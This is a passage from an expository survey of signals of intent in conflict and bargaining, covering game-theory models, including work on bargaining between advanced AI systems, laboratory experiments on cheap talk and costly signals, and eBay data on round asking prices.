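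A state that hasn't challenged is known to read its rival's commitment, so the rival claims as much as the state will concede. Suppose that a share $x$ of the territory is worth $\sqrt{x}$, that each state holds half, and that each has an even chance of winning everything in a war. If war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05, refusing to concede is worth 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. About a fifth of the territory is worth the same, since $\sqrt{0.2025} = 0.45$, so the rival can claim about four fifths. If war reduces each side's payoff by 0.5, refusing is worth nothing, and the rival can claim all the territory.

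A higher cost of war therefore makes it worse to challenge a state that is also challenging, but more profitable to challenge one that isn't. Baliga and Sjöström prove that, between evenly matched states, the second effect is stronger until war is costly enough that the responding state is willing to concede everything. Beyond that point, only the first effect remains. If the private cost of a challenge is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, the chance of a clash in this example rises from 33 per cent when war costs 0.05 to 38 per cent when it costs 0.5, then falls to 22 per cent when it costs 0.9.

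They suggest this may explain why the Cold War had so many provocations. Schelling reported that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told an American visitor that Berlin was not worth a war to the United States. When the visitor asked whether it was worth one to the Soviet Union, Khrushchev said no, but pointed out that it was the Americans who would have to cross a frontier.

An advantage in striking first also makes clashes more likely, because the responding state concedes more. It can also reverse the best reply to an expected challenge. With no such advantage and a war cost of 0.05, a challenge gains a state 0.19 against a passive rival, before counting its private cost, and nothing against a rival that also challenges. A state therefore has less reason to challenge if it expects its rival to do so. If a lone challenger wins 80 per cent of wars instead of half, the gain is 0.28 against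 a passive rival and 0.30 against one that also challenges, so expecting a challenge gives a state more reason to make one. Escalation comes from confidence that the rival will hold back in the first case, and from fear of the rival in the second.

In the model, a state that builds settlements on disputed land to look committed invites a challenge. The settlements give it more to lose in a war, so it will give up more land to avoid one. Defences that make a war less damaging discourage a challenge, because the state that builds them will concede less.

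### Claims that are hard to see

In this model, a state responding to a challenge sees exactly how much its rival has claimed. In real disputes, the size of a claim is often less clear. The United States, for example, may not know whether a Chinese installation on a contested island is civilian or military. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) studies a claimant that takes some amount of a prize and a responder that gets only a noisy signal of how much. The responder then accepts the claim or fights, and a fight leaves both with 0. The claimant can take more than the whole prize, in which case the responder would do worse by accepting than by fighting.

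In any equilibrium where the responder sometimes accepts, the claimant takes exactly the whole prize. The responder then gets 0 whether it accepts or fights. In the most peaceful equilibrium, it accepts if the signal looks mild enough. It can't accept every time, because the claimant would then take even more. So some fights must happen, even though both sides know each other's preferences and the responder correctly infers what the claimant has taken.

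More noise leads to more fights. The two sides agree about 70 per cent of the time when the standard deviation of the noise is half the prize, but only 38 per cent of the time when it equals the whole prize. (Wolitzky gives the 70 per cent figure for a variance of 0.5, but his equation gives about 56 per cent at that variance.) Free messages don't help, because the claimant would describe any claim as modest.

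The responder gets 0 on average however clearly it sees the claim, so the claimant receives the whole benefit of greater clarity. When the two sides take turns making claims, each does better if its rival sees its claims more clearly and if it sees its rival's claims less clearly. Wolitzky suggests that a firm may benefit from having skilled lawyers, who write clear offers, and a busy chief executive, who can't study counteroffers closely. Schelling similarly noted that someone who is known to be out of reach "cannot be deterred from his own commitment by the receipt of the other's".

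In a repeated dispute, deterrence also depends on whether the claimant knows what the responder saw. When both see a sufficiently informative signal, the responder can set a threshold and fight whenever the signal crosses it. If the responder did not fight, both sides would see that deterrence had failed. When only the responder sees the signal, Wolitzky finds that a large class of strategies cannot deter the claimant from taking everything.

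### Commitments that depend on each other

B could benefit from reading A's choice if it committed beforehand to a rule of fighting if A fights and conceding if A concedes. A would then get −2 by fighting and 2 by conceding, so it would concede, and both would get 2. But this works only if A learns the rule before choosing. If A is known to read B's rules, B does better with a harsher one, such as fighting whatever A does. The problem of who looks first then applies to choosing rules as well as actions.

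In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk studies how far this problem remains for bargainers with much greater powers of commitment, such as advanced AI systems. The model has two bargainers, Alice and Bob. Each chooses a *program* that takes the other's program as input and determines what to demand and what to do if the demands are incompatible. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half. Before choosing a program, each can also open or close channels that reveal the other's commitments. All their commitments are credible and neither has private information, so two of the three usual explanations for conflict don't apply.

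*Taboo "equilibrium"* (DiGiovanni, 2026) considers three ways Alice and Bob might make sure their demands are compatible, and argues that each can fail.

Bob could look up Alice's program on a trusted server before choosing his own. But Alice can write her program to demand more if he looked, since someone who looks probably intends to adapt. If she can't write such a program, she can monitor the server and commit to a high demand as soon as he has looked. Bob is then in the same position as the known reader in the fishing ground example, and he may prefer to choose his program without looking at hers.

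He could also choose blind but have his program lower its demand whenever the two demands are incompatible. Alice can respond by having her program demand more from any program that does this.

Finally, Bob might expect Alice to reason exactly as he does. If each were sure the other would make the same choice, both could safely make a fair demand. DiGiovanni answers that two agents can accept the same theory of rational choice and still reach different decisions, because they may model the dispute differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations.

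He explains why a capable bargainer might refuse to adapt, but not how often this would happen. He doesn't claim that conflict is inevitable, or that risking it is always rational. Alice could also be discouraged from setting her trap for readers, because if Bob looked and then stood firm anyway, her higher demand would make a conflict more likely.

### Whether equilibrium is the right prediction

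DiGiovanni thinks Nash equilibrium is a strange prediction for bargainers who have a reason not to find out each other's plans. He would rather start with what each side is likely to believe about the other and work out what it will do. For example, each of the two states that saw a 40 per cent chance of a fight did what was best given its beliefs, but the two were not in equilibrium.

One objection is that capable agents will learn to predict each other, as rational players learn to play an equilibrium in some formal models. DiGiovanni replies that a rival's past behaviour may be a poor guide, because the rival has since revised its own beliefs and the earlier disputes may have been less serious. This seems more convincing for a single high-stakes encounter than for repeated ones, such as those between two fishing fleets that meet every season.

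Baliga and Sjöström's model supports a better defence of equilibrium. In it, some states will challenge whatever the rival does, and others never will. If the states are uncertain enough about each other's costs, step-by-step reasoning like that in the arms race model leaves each type of state only one possible choice. Neither state needs to observe the other's plan, and clashes still occur. But both must know how likely each type is, and their only options must be to challenge or not. DiGiovanni accepts that models with private information are an improvement, but still objects that they represent uncertainty about facts such as costs, whereas Alice is uncertain about which program Bob will choose.

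Equilibrium analysis can also identify what better institutions could achieve. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes a theorem about tools such as contracts that make payments depend on actions. If every player strictly prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, these tools can make that outcome an equilibrium too. In the fishing ground example, the states could agree that if only one of them sails, it must pay the other 3. Conceding is then the better choice whatever the other does, and both get 2. The theorem shows that a peaceful equilibrium exists, but it doesn't guarantee that the states will reach it. A state that puts the chance of meeting its rival's navy below one third expects more than 2 from fighting without a contract, so it may refuse to sign.

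### Adjusting only to those who did not exploit it

Bob's program was vulnerable because it lowered its demand even when its opponent had raised its own demand to take advantage of this. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) propose *renegotiation programs*, which avoid this weakness. Each consists of a default program, which makes the demands its owner would have made anyway, and a rule for replacing wasteful outcomes with better ones. When two such programs meet, each calculates the outcome their defaults would produce. If both rules replace that outcome with the same improvement, which must leave neither side worse off, the programs carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

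In one of the paper's examples, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for the people they represent. There are three possible times. The first is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants disagree, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each person may think the other's program will probably give way to one that always insists on its favourite time. Both then submit programs that insist, and there is no meeting. With renegotiation programs, they could fall back on the third time and get 1 each.

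Alice can't exploit this by demanding more from Bob's renegotiation program than she would have demanded from his default, because her program would then no longer qualify for renegotiation and would face Bob's original demand. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that Bob is never worse off in expectation for being willing to renegotiate, provided he is certain that Alice's program won't punish him for it.

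The two sides must still agree on which improvement to make, which could restart the original dispute. The paper proposes that each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, depending on the other's program, and that the final outcome come from the overlap. Under similar assumptions about punishment, each side can safely accept outcomes that raise the other's payoff only up to a minimum, which is the least the other could get from any *efficient* outcome. An outcome is efficient if it cannot be improved for one side without hurting the other. If both sides accept such payoff-raising outcomes, each is guaranteed its minimum.

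In the scheduling example, the minimum is 1. Over the fishing ground it is only 0, because leaving everything to the rival is efficient. This is still better than −2, but the proof takes each side's beliefs about the other as given, and those beliefs may change once clashes become less harmful. Suppose both states knew that renegotiation would replace any clash with an outcome worth 0 to each, such as leaving the ground unfished. Fighting would then be worth 0 against a fighter and 4 against a conceder, while conceding would be worth 0 and 2. Both would fight by default and get 0, less than the 1 they average without renegotiation. If an equal split replaced the clash, both would still fight by default, but each would get 2. Renegotiation is therefore much more attractive when both sides can expect a good outcome to replace the clash.

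It also requires a lot of verification. Each program must be able to read the other's code exactly, check that it has the right structure and calculate what the two defaults would do. The owners must be unable to swap programs afterwards. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is idealised, but suggest that countries could approximate it with climate laws whose terms depend on other countries' laws.

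### Disclosure on condition

Renegotiation programs deal with incompatible demands between parties that know each other's stakes. When the parties also have secrets, one may withhold information that would prevent a war, because the other could also use that information against it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example in which one country doesn't know whether another's army is strong. Inspectors could find out, but they would also learn which of two places is the army's weak point.

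Suppose the first country gains 1 from a surprise attack on the right place and loses 2 from an attack on the wrong place. A blind attack is worth ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −0.5, so the first country won't attack blind. The inspectors' report would show it the right place, making an attack worth 1. The second country therefore keeps the inspectors out, even if its army is strong and proof of its strength would have secured a peaceful settlement. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers too little and the two go to war.

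The proposed solution is a commitment device that discloses its owner's secrets only to a party whose own device commits it to disclose in return and carry out an agreed settlement. Any other party learns nothing and is punished. The second country could then admit inspectors because the first had already committed not to attack the weak point. The device must keep secrets from other parties because an owner that disclosed them unconditionally would be vulnerable to the opponent it was trying to punish.

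DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each party at least as much as it could expect while the others punished it. The basic version discloses information only to the exact devices named in the agreement, so that two devices don't wait for each other indefinitely. As a result, it rejects a differently written device that behaves the same way. A version using computer programs is less strict, but it yields only an approximate equilibrium.

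Parties in this model can withhold information but can't fake it, and each device can recognise what the others have committed to. An army's strength may be fairly easy to prove, but a promise not to use what the inspectors learned is much harder to check. Clifton suggests that AI systems could let copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what the bargain requires. He also warns that a very complex agent's willingness to fight may be impossible to determine without resource-intensive simulations. Making commitments only somewhat more credible could even be harmful, because parties may then make more threats and end up carrying out more of them.

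## Laboratory experiments with people

In a laboratory, experimenters can set what each outcome is worth and control who can say what to whom. If people then behave differently when one of them can send a message, the message is very probably the reason. In most experiments on signals of intent, students sit at separate desks, study a table of payoffs, play against anonymous strangers, and are paid according to what both sides chose.

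### One speaker or two

In Farrell's model of the market game, two firms that can both speak will usually both announce a fight. In their 1989 experiment, Cooper and colleagues had people play a game of this kind, the battle of the sexes, under four conditions: no messages, a message from one player only, one round of messages from both, and three rounds from both. Players made compatible choices more often when they could talk, and one-way messages helped most. There was more conflict when both players spoke, but three rounds of messages worked better than one.

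Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, studied a version in which each player also had private information and the messages were about that information. About 80 per cent of players told the truth, and players again earned more when only one of them sent messages.

In the stag hunt, where each player mainly needs reassurance, messages from both players can work better than messages from one. The same four economists tested such a game in *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992). Two players got 1,000 points each if both hunted stag. A player who hunted rabbits got 800 whatever the other did, and a lone stag hunter got nothing. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, the players never both hunted stag without messages, but they did so 53 per cent of the time when one player sent messages and 90 per cent when both did.

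Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff in this game only if the other player is more than 80 per cent likely to do the same, since 0.8 × 1,000 = 800. *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness 1998) reports that listeners hunted stag after 82 per cent of "stag" announcements in the first 11 rounds, so speakers gained almost nothing on average by keeping their word. Joint stag hunts fell from 65 per cent in those rounds to 53 per cent later. When both players spoke, each heard that the other was willing to hunt stag, which presumably removed much of the doubt.

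Messages can also reassure people in larger groups. In *The effects of costless pre-play communication* (Blume and Ortmann, 2007), 252 students, in groups of nine, each chose an effort level from 1 to 7. In one version, pay depended on the lowest effort in the group. A student who chose 7 earned $1.30 if everyone else did too but $0.10 if anyone chose 1, while choosing 1 guaranteed $0.70. When students could first send the group a number, groups came closer to everyone choosing 7.

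### Testing Aumann's objection

In the 1992 game, a player who plans to hunt rabbits gets 800 whatever the other player does, and so has no reason to mislead them. Aumann's objection was about games in which the rabbit hunter does better if the other player hunts stag. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the objection with 252 students in Barcelona. If both players hunted stag, each got 90 pesetas, and if both hunted rabbits, each got 70. If only one hunted stag, the rabbit hunter got 80 and the stag hunter got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version.

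In each of ten rounds, one player in each pair marked a slip of paper that read "I intend to play" followed by a choice of action. Both players then chose an action. Senders marked "stag" 95 per cent of the time. After a "stag" message, 94 per cent of senders and 94 per cent of receivers chose stag. The results were nearly the same in all three versions of the game, even though a receiver needed to be only two-thirds sure that the sender would choose stag in the mildest version and seven-eighths sure in the harshest. Without messages, players chose stag only 35 per cent of the time.

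Farrell had suggested that Aumann's objection would have more force if the sender chose an action before a message. In theory the order shouldn't matter, because the receiver sees only the message either way. Charness's 1998 version of the study reports a test with 36 people, using the payoffs in which a lone stag hunter gets 10. The table compares it with the other treatments that used those payoffs.

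| | Message chosen first | Action chosen first | No messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Senders who said "stag"** | 95% | 82% | – |
| **Both hunted stag** | 88% | 38% | 13% |
| **Both hunted rabbits** | 3% | 44% | 43% |
| **Only one hunted stag** | 9% | 18% | 44% |
| **Average payoff implied by these outcomes** | 85 | 73 | 62 |

When senders had already acted, only 84 of the 147 who said "stag" had chosen it. Against the average sender, a receiver would have made about 56 pesetas by hunting stag and 76 by hunting rabbits, so believing the message was a mistake. Receivers still hunted stag after 56 per cent of these messages. (This figure is from Charness's table of outcomes. His text gives 52 per cent.) Behaviour varied between the six groups. Two hunted almost nothing but stag, two soon hunted almost nothing but rabbits, and two never settled.

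Messages still raised earnings under the reversed order, partly because some senders were honest when it cost them money. Of the 95 senders who had already chosen rabbits, 32 said so and 63 lied. The honest senders' partners all hunted rabbits too, so these pairs avoided the worst outcome, in which one player waits alone for the stag. Ellingsen and Östling's model requires a small preference for honesty, and this is decent evidence that some people have one.

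People evidently keep a promise much more readily when it is self-committing. Charness used the same slips of paper in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Senders promised to cooperate 79 per cent of the time but kept the promise only about one time in ten. Receivers cooperated about as rarely, so the promises did not fool them.

Another experiment that Charness describes, by Clark, Kay and Sefton, supports Aumann's objection better. Both players sent messages, and a player who hunted rabbit got 900 if the other hunted stag and 700 otherwise. Players said "stag" 81 per cent of the time but hunted it only 42 per cent, compared with 19 per cent without messages. When both had said "stag", they hunted it half the time. When the same experimenters repeated the 1992 game, in which nobody gains by misleading, players who had both said "stag"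 hunted it 96 per cent of the time.

The temptation to mislead therefore seems to weaken messages without making them useless. Risk alone is unlikely to explain the weak result, because Charness's harshest version required just as much confidence in the other player, and both players still hunted stag 86 per cent of the time. The two experiments also differed in whether one or both players spoke, whether they wrote on paper, and which students took part, and these results alone don't show which differences mattered.

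### Words and past actions in Chicken

A party can also judge its opponent by what the opponent did last time. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, a draft of a paper published in 2002, compared such evidence with messages. They ran 13 sessions of 20 people each at the University of Pittsburgh. Players met a different opponent in each of ten rounds. In some sessions, one player in each pair sent a message about their plan. In others, one player saw what the opponent had done in the previous round against somebody else. In the control sessions, players got neither kind of information.

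One of Duffy and Feltovich's games was Chicken. Each player got 70 if both conceded and 40 if both fought. If only one fought, that player got 80 and the other got 50. In the mixed equilibrium, both players fight a quarter of the time, as in the fishing ground example. The shares and average payoffs below follow from the totals they report.

| | Neither | Message | Past action |
|---|---|---|---|
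| **Both fought** | 22.5% | 17.0% | 14.7% |
| **Only one fought** | 47.5% | 53.2% | 43.8% |
| **Both conceded** | 30.0% | 29.8% | 41.5% |
| **Average payoff per player** | 60.9 | 62.2 | 63.4 |

Messages prevented about a quarter of the clashes, mostly because one side gave way to the other. Senders' messages partly predicted what they would do, and receivers adjusted their choices accordingly. But the average gain was only 1.3 points, too small to distinguish reliably from chance. The result falls between the implication of Aumann's reasoning that receivers would learn nothing from the messages and Ellingsen and Östling's prediction that the receiver would always give way.

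Seeing the opponent's last action helped more, and in a different way, by making mutual concession more common. Players conceded 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent in the control sessions. This is slightly surprising, because they knew that a later opponent might see what they did, which gave them a reason to fight in order to appear willing to fight. One possible explanation is that people are kinder to those who have cooperated, as Duffy and Feltovich note earlier experiments had found.

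In the stag hunt, by contrast, messages helped players coordinate more than past actions did. Players made matching choices 51 per cent of the time with no information, 67 per cent when one had seen the other's last action and 84 per cent when one had sent a message. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages and past actions each raised cooperation from 22 to 40 per cent. Messages were therefore most useful where the sender had least reason to lie, broadly as Farrell and Rabin would predict, but they also had an effect in the prisoner's dilemma, where theory predicts none.

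Bracht and Feltovich compared the effects of past behavior and promises in a trust game, where an investor decides whether to hand money to someone who may keep it all. Letting the investor see what that person had done before made cooperation much more common, while promises had little effect. The investor has good reason to doubt a promise, because the other player wants the money whether or not they plan to return any.

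In a follow-up, *Words, Deeds and Lies*, Duffy and Feltovich showed receivers both the sender's current message and the sender's previous action. Outcomes improved when the two agreed and got worse when they conflicted. In one treatment, receivers also saw the sender's previous message, so they could tell whether the sender had lied to the last opponent.

### Free threats and the first challenger

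All these players knew each other's payoffs. In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, Tingley and Walter (2011) tested threats from people whose resolve was hidden. Sixteen students played defenders and 16 played entrants. Each defender faced eight entrants in turn, and each entrant could challenge or stay out. One defender in three was strong and did better by fighting a challenger. The others were weak and got 160 for conceding and 70 for fighting. Entrants didn't know which kind they faced, but they could see how the defender had responded to earlier challenges.

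The participants played this game five times without messages, then played it with messages. Before each entrant's decision, the defender had to tell that entrant whether it would fight. Later entrants did not see the message, so a defender whose bluff failed lost nothing by having made the threat. Defenders threatened to fight 91 per cent of the time.

If a defender faced only one entrant, these threats should achieve nothing, for the same reason that free threats fail over the fishing ground. Tingley and Walter derive this result but did not run the one-shot game. With eight entrants, a weak defender has a reason to fight the first one, because giving up 90 may scare off later entrants. Threats should still add nothing, since both types of defender want to send them.

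Threats worked very well at the start. Without messages, 83 per cent of first entrants challenged the defender, but only 38 per cent did after a threat. In the second period, when the defender had not yet faced a challenge, the figures were 100 per cent without messages and 52 per cent after a threat. The effect disappeared after that. By then, entrants could see how the defender had behaved, which was good evidence of whether the defender was strong or weak. Strong defenders conceded less than 1 per cent of the time, and weak ones about 46 per cent.

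Entrants who heeded an early threat were probably not gullible. In the equilibrium of the repeated game, weak defenders fight early entrants to build a reputation, so early entrants should stay out. Without messages, most people entered anyway, and threats moved their choices closer to the equilibrium. Tingley and Walter suggest that a threat shows the defender understands the game. If so, a threat is better evidence of the defender's competence than of their resolve.

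Weak defenders also fought somewhat more often after threatening. In the first period, the same people were 16 percentage points more likely to fight than they had been without messages, though the evidence is borderline. Weak defenders who had already conceded to an earlier entrant had no reputation left to protect, yet they chose to fight 17 per cent of the time after a threat and less than 3 per cent without messages. Only eight people contributed to this comparison, but a wish to be consistent or honest seems to explain the difference better than any calculation about later entrants.

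A further difficulty is that messages always came in the second half of the session, after players had gained experience. Behaviour had changed little over the five repetitions without messages, so learning probably doesn't account for such a large drop in challenges. Running half the sessions in the opposite order would have shown whether it did.

Other experiments on conflicting interests, which Tingley and Walter review, give less encouragement to those who make free threats:

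- Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher found that talk made little difference when one bargainer knew the size of the sum at stake and the other did not.
- Croson, Boles and Murnighan found that bargainers could gain from lies for a while, but that their partners later punished them.
- Sundali and Seale found that people deciding whether to enter a market exaggerated their intention to do so, and that others took no notice.

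### Talking before an arms race

*Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict* (Khan, 2017) tested Baliga and Sjöström's arms-race model with 160 people at the University of Birmingham. The experiment tested both the model's spiral of fear and whether free messages could stop it. Each person played once, in one of four treatments with 40 people each.

One player in ten was very tough and earned more by arming whatever the other did, four in ten were fairly tough, and half were mild. Two unarmed players got 14 points each, and an unarmed player facing an armed one got 3. A mild player who armed got 5 if the other player also armed and 10 if not. In two of the treatments, a slightly lower cost of arming raised those two payoffs to 6 and 11, which was meant to set off the spiral of fear.

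Without messages, 22 of 40 players armed at the higher cost and 26 of 40 at the lower cost, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Khan suggests that players did not follow the long chain of reasoning that the spiral requires. The incentive to arm was also tiny. A mild player who expected every tougher player to arm, and every other mild player not to, would have gained at most eight pence by arming at the lower cost. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether such spirals occur when fear gives people a stronger reason to arm.

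When players could exchange free-form messages before choosing, far fewer armed, only 3 of 40 in each treatment. Both sides gained, since peace was the best outcome for everyone except very tough players.

But talk probably didn't work the way the theory describes. In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, only fairly tough players say "hawk". Two players who both say "hawk" stay unarmed, two who both say "dove" stay unarmed unless one is very tough, and two who send different messages both arm. With Khan's mix of players, 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48 per cent of pairs would have sent different messages, and about 54 per cent of players would have armed, but only 7.5 per cent did. (The theory assumes far fewer tough players than Khan used, so it doesn't strictly predict 54 per cent here.) Each treatment had four very tough players, so at least one of them must have stayed unarmed even though this lowered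 their payoff.

Talking freely may have led strangers to trust each other, or to feel obliged to keep a promise, in a way that choosing between two fixed words would not. Khan proposes testing fixed messages next, which would help to separate these possibilities.

Khan also tested whether an outsider could provoke conflict by recommending an aggressive choice. In some treatments, more players made the aggressive choice after a recommendation, but none of the differences were statistically significant.

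### Paying to be believed

Costly signals should work better than free threats in a dispute over a prize, provided the other side reads them correctly. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, designed three experiments to test whether it does. He randomly gave some senders high resolve and let them pay a cost they could not recover. The resolute senders were more likely to pay, so paying was a sign of resolve. But receivers did not give way as the senders expected.

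This gap can make a signal worse than useless. A resolute challenger for the fishing ground gets 1 on average if it makes a free threat and has to fight. If it first spends 4 on an exercise and the holder yields with probability $y$, it gets

$$10y + (1-y) - 4 = 9y - 3$$

This is more than 1 only if $y$ is above 4/9. If the holder ignores the exercise and always resists, the challenger gets −3 and the holder ends up in a clash it would have done better to avoid. So both sides lose when the receiver fails to read an informative signal. Quek's result concerns only costs paid in advance, one of the four kinds he later distinguished. Receivers may respond differently when a sender pays only if it backs down.

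People can also put too much trust in a signal. In *Real-effort and Communication*, Bradley (2024) varied how much work senders had to do to make a promise. Receivers trusted promises that took more work more often, although the senders who made them were not significantly more trustworthy. When Bradley asked receivers directly, they did not say they thought these promises were more reliable. They may therefore have been responding to the sender's effort itself rather than using it to predict what the sender would do.

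Turning down money can also be a costly signal of what a player plans to do. Suppose a firm in the market game can take a sure payoff of 2 or compete for the market. Competing gives it 3 if it enters alone and 1 if it stays out while its rival enters. A firm that refuses the 2 must be hoping for 3, so its rival should expect it to enter and should stay out. Game theorists call this reasoning *forward induction*.

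Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993), in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, offered one player in each pair a choice of this kind. The offer changed how people played, but the results gave only limited support to forward induction. Part of the effect came from singling out one of two otherwise identical players, which gave both a way to decide who should get their preferred outcome. An outsider who saw only the choices could easily mistake this effect for a successful signal.

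Visible preparations for a fight also tell a rival when it is safe to attack. In *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2021), two players earned money over many rounds and could spend some of it on weapons. The player with more weapons could pay to strike, which destroyed almost all of the other's earning power and its ability to strike back. A balance of weapons helped to prevent attacks. Weapons also deterred attacks better when neither player could see the other's stock, presumably because neither could then be sure of having more.

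### Small stakes and inexperienced players

Laboratory results are valuable mainly because real crises are hard to interpret. Tingley and Walter point out that leaders often combine words with costly moves, and that rivals already have some idea of how tough those leaders are. If a rival gives way, an observer can't easily tell whether the words influenced the decision. In the laboratory, the experimenter can add a message without changing the payoffs. Random assignment also prevents resolute people from choosing which disputes to enter, as states can.

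The stakes in these experiments, however, were small. Each point in Duffy and Feltovich's Chicken was a 1 per cent chance of a dollar, so a clash left each player about 30 cents worse off than if both had conceded. A mild player in Khan's experiment lost £4.50 if both sides armed instead of staying peaceful. People may keep their word more readily when a lie would earn them only pennies. They may also be more willing to risk a clash that costs so little, so it isn't clear whether higher stakes would make threats more or less effective.

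Experience is the other large difference. Most of these players were students new to the game, and some of the results depend on that. If early threats worked in Tingley and Walter's experiment because they showed who understood the game, they should work less well between people who all understand it. Tingley and Walter suspect that leaders vary in skill about as much as students do, but they have no direct evidence and suggest testing military officers and diplomats. Entrants in their experiment stopped responding to threats once they could see how a defender had acted before, and foreign ministries usually have a long record of each other's behaviour.

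## Records of real negotiations and crises

Outside the laboratory, the clearest evidence on signals of intent comes from millions of small negotiations over collectibles. Evidence from crises between states is much more limited.

### Round prices on eBay

An eBay seller can set an asking price and invite offers. A buyer can then pay the asking price or offer less, and the seller has 48 hours to accept, refuse or make a counter-offer. *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2015) stud一ies 10.5 million such listings of coins, stamps, toys and other collectibles, with asking prices between $50 and $550. About 2.8 million attracted an offer and 2.1 million sold.

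Items listed at a multiple of $100 drew offers 8 to 12 per cent lower than items priced slightly higher or lower, but were 15 to 25 per cent more likely to sell. Backus and colleagues think many sellers choose a round number to let buyers know that they will take less for a quick sale. They treat this as cheap talk because a seller could just as easily ask a precise price nearby. As in Farrell and Gibbons's model, the eager party accepts a worse price to avoid losing the deal.

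They argue that to show a separating equilibrium exists in real data, researchers need evidence that sellers who send different signals differ, that buyers respond as if they know this, and that neither kind of seller would gain by copying the other.

To test the first, they compared sellers asking about $100 who had received offers worth the same fraction of their asking price. Sellers asking exactly $100 accepted more often than those asking a precise price nearby, and asked for less when they made a counter-offer instead.

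Buyers' beliefs are harder to observe, so Backus and colleagues looked at what buyers clicked on. Search results show little more than a title, a small picture and a price. Round-priced items appeared in fewer searches than items at nearby prices, yet buyers opened them more often. Buyers of items listed at $100, $200 or $300 were also less likely to pay the full asking price than buyers of items at nearby prices, which suggests they expected the seller to bargain. At $400 and $500 there was no clear difference.

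The third test looks for a trade-off between price and speed. The table compares round-priced items with items at nearby prices.

| Asking price | First offer | Final price | Time to sale | Chance of selling within 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$100** | $5.37 lower | $5.58 lower | 14 days shorter | 4.8 points higher |
| **$300** | $18.74 lower | $17.04 lower | 11 days shorter | 4.1 points higher |
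| **$500** | $39.43 lower | $35.76 lower | 10 days shorter | 3.1 points higher |

Some rough arithmetic shows who should choose which price. Items listed near $100 sold within 60 days 13.3 per cent of the time, for about $82.30. At exactly $100, the figures were 18.1 per cent and $76.70. If an unsold item is worth $v$ to the seller, the two prices are equally good when

$$0.133(82.3 - v) = 0.181(76.7 - v)$$

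which gives a $v$ of about $61. A seller who values the item at less than that does better with the round price, and a seller who values it at more does better with the precise one. This takes the averages at face value. Backus and colleagues tried to calculate how impatient a seller would have to be to find the two prices equally attractive, and got wildly different answers depending on what they assumed about sellers' costs. They have shown that a trade-off exists, but not that each seller makes the right choice.

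### Other explanations for the low offers

Round-priced items may draw low offers because they are worse in ways that buyers can see in the photographs but researchers can't see in the data. Backus and colleagues tested this with items that British sellers had listed in pounds and that were also shown to American buyers. A price of £100 looks round to a British buyer, but eBay's search page converts it into a dollar amount that isn't round for an American. If quality explained the low offers, buyers from both countries should have reduced their offers equally.

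British buyers reduced their first offers by more than American buyers did. The difference was £2.21 at £100 and £15.33 at £500. As a share of the asking price, this is about 40 to 70 per cent of the effect in the main data. Backus and colleagues regard this estimate as a lower bound, because Americans saw the price in pounds once they opened the listing. But differences between the items could also explain part of the original effect. The effect also shrinks when they compare different listings by the same seller. At $100, the reduction in first offers falls from $4.84 to $1.19, though at $500 it falls only from $31 to $24.

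Another possibility is that careless sellers pick round numbers and buyers take advantage of them. Backus and colleagues give four reasons to doubt this:

- The loss is very large for a careless mistake, especially among people who take trouble over the design and timing of their listings. By comparison, prices at wholesale car auctions drop by only 1.2 to 1.6 per cent when a car's mileage passes a multiple of 10,000.
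- If buyers were hunting for careless sellers, they would compete with one another and push the offers back up.
- A seller who doesn't know what an item is worth should wait and learn from the offers. Sellers with round prices settle sooner.
- The most experienced sellers often use round prices, and the discount is larger for them than for others.

The last reason is the strongest, but some beginners may still choose round prices out of carelessness. Sellers are most likely to use round prices in their first listings and use them less as they gain experience. Some sellers are probably signalling, while others are just picking an easy number. A round price can still be a useful signal as long as the sellers who use one are, on average, readier to settle.

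A price of $99.99 had nearly the same effect as $100, so the signal seems to depend on convention rather than the number itself. Buyers' offers work similarly, since sellers bargained harder with buyers who opened with a round number. The pattern is much weaker for houses in Illinois. Those listed at round prices sold for 0.15 per cent less, or about $600, after Backus and colleagues allowed for differences between estate agents. The researchers had no records of unsold houses, so they could not check whether round prices made a sale quicker or more likely.

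Written messages can also help bargainers reach a deal. Backus and Tadelis (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, describe how eBay's German site began letting desktop users add messages to their offers in May 2016. Mobile users got the feature much later, which gave the researchers a comparison group. Messages raised the chance of a deal by 7 per cent among those who sent them. The benefit grew over the first four weeks, as regular sellers changed what they wrote. Experienced sellers were polite without gushing and mentioned fees that buyers might not expect. Some of the gain may therefore have come from facts about the transaction rather than from signals of how much a seller would concede.

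### A private answer in 1876

Diplomats also exchange private messages that require no sacrifice to send, and archives sometimes show how the recipient interpreted them. In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied delicately that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against its interests.

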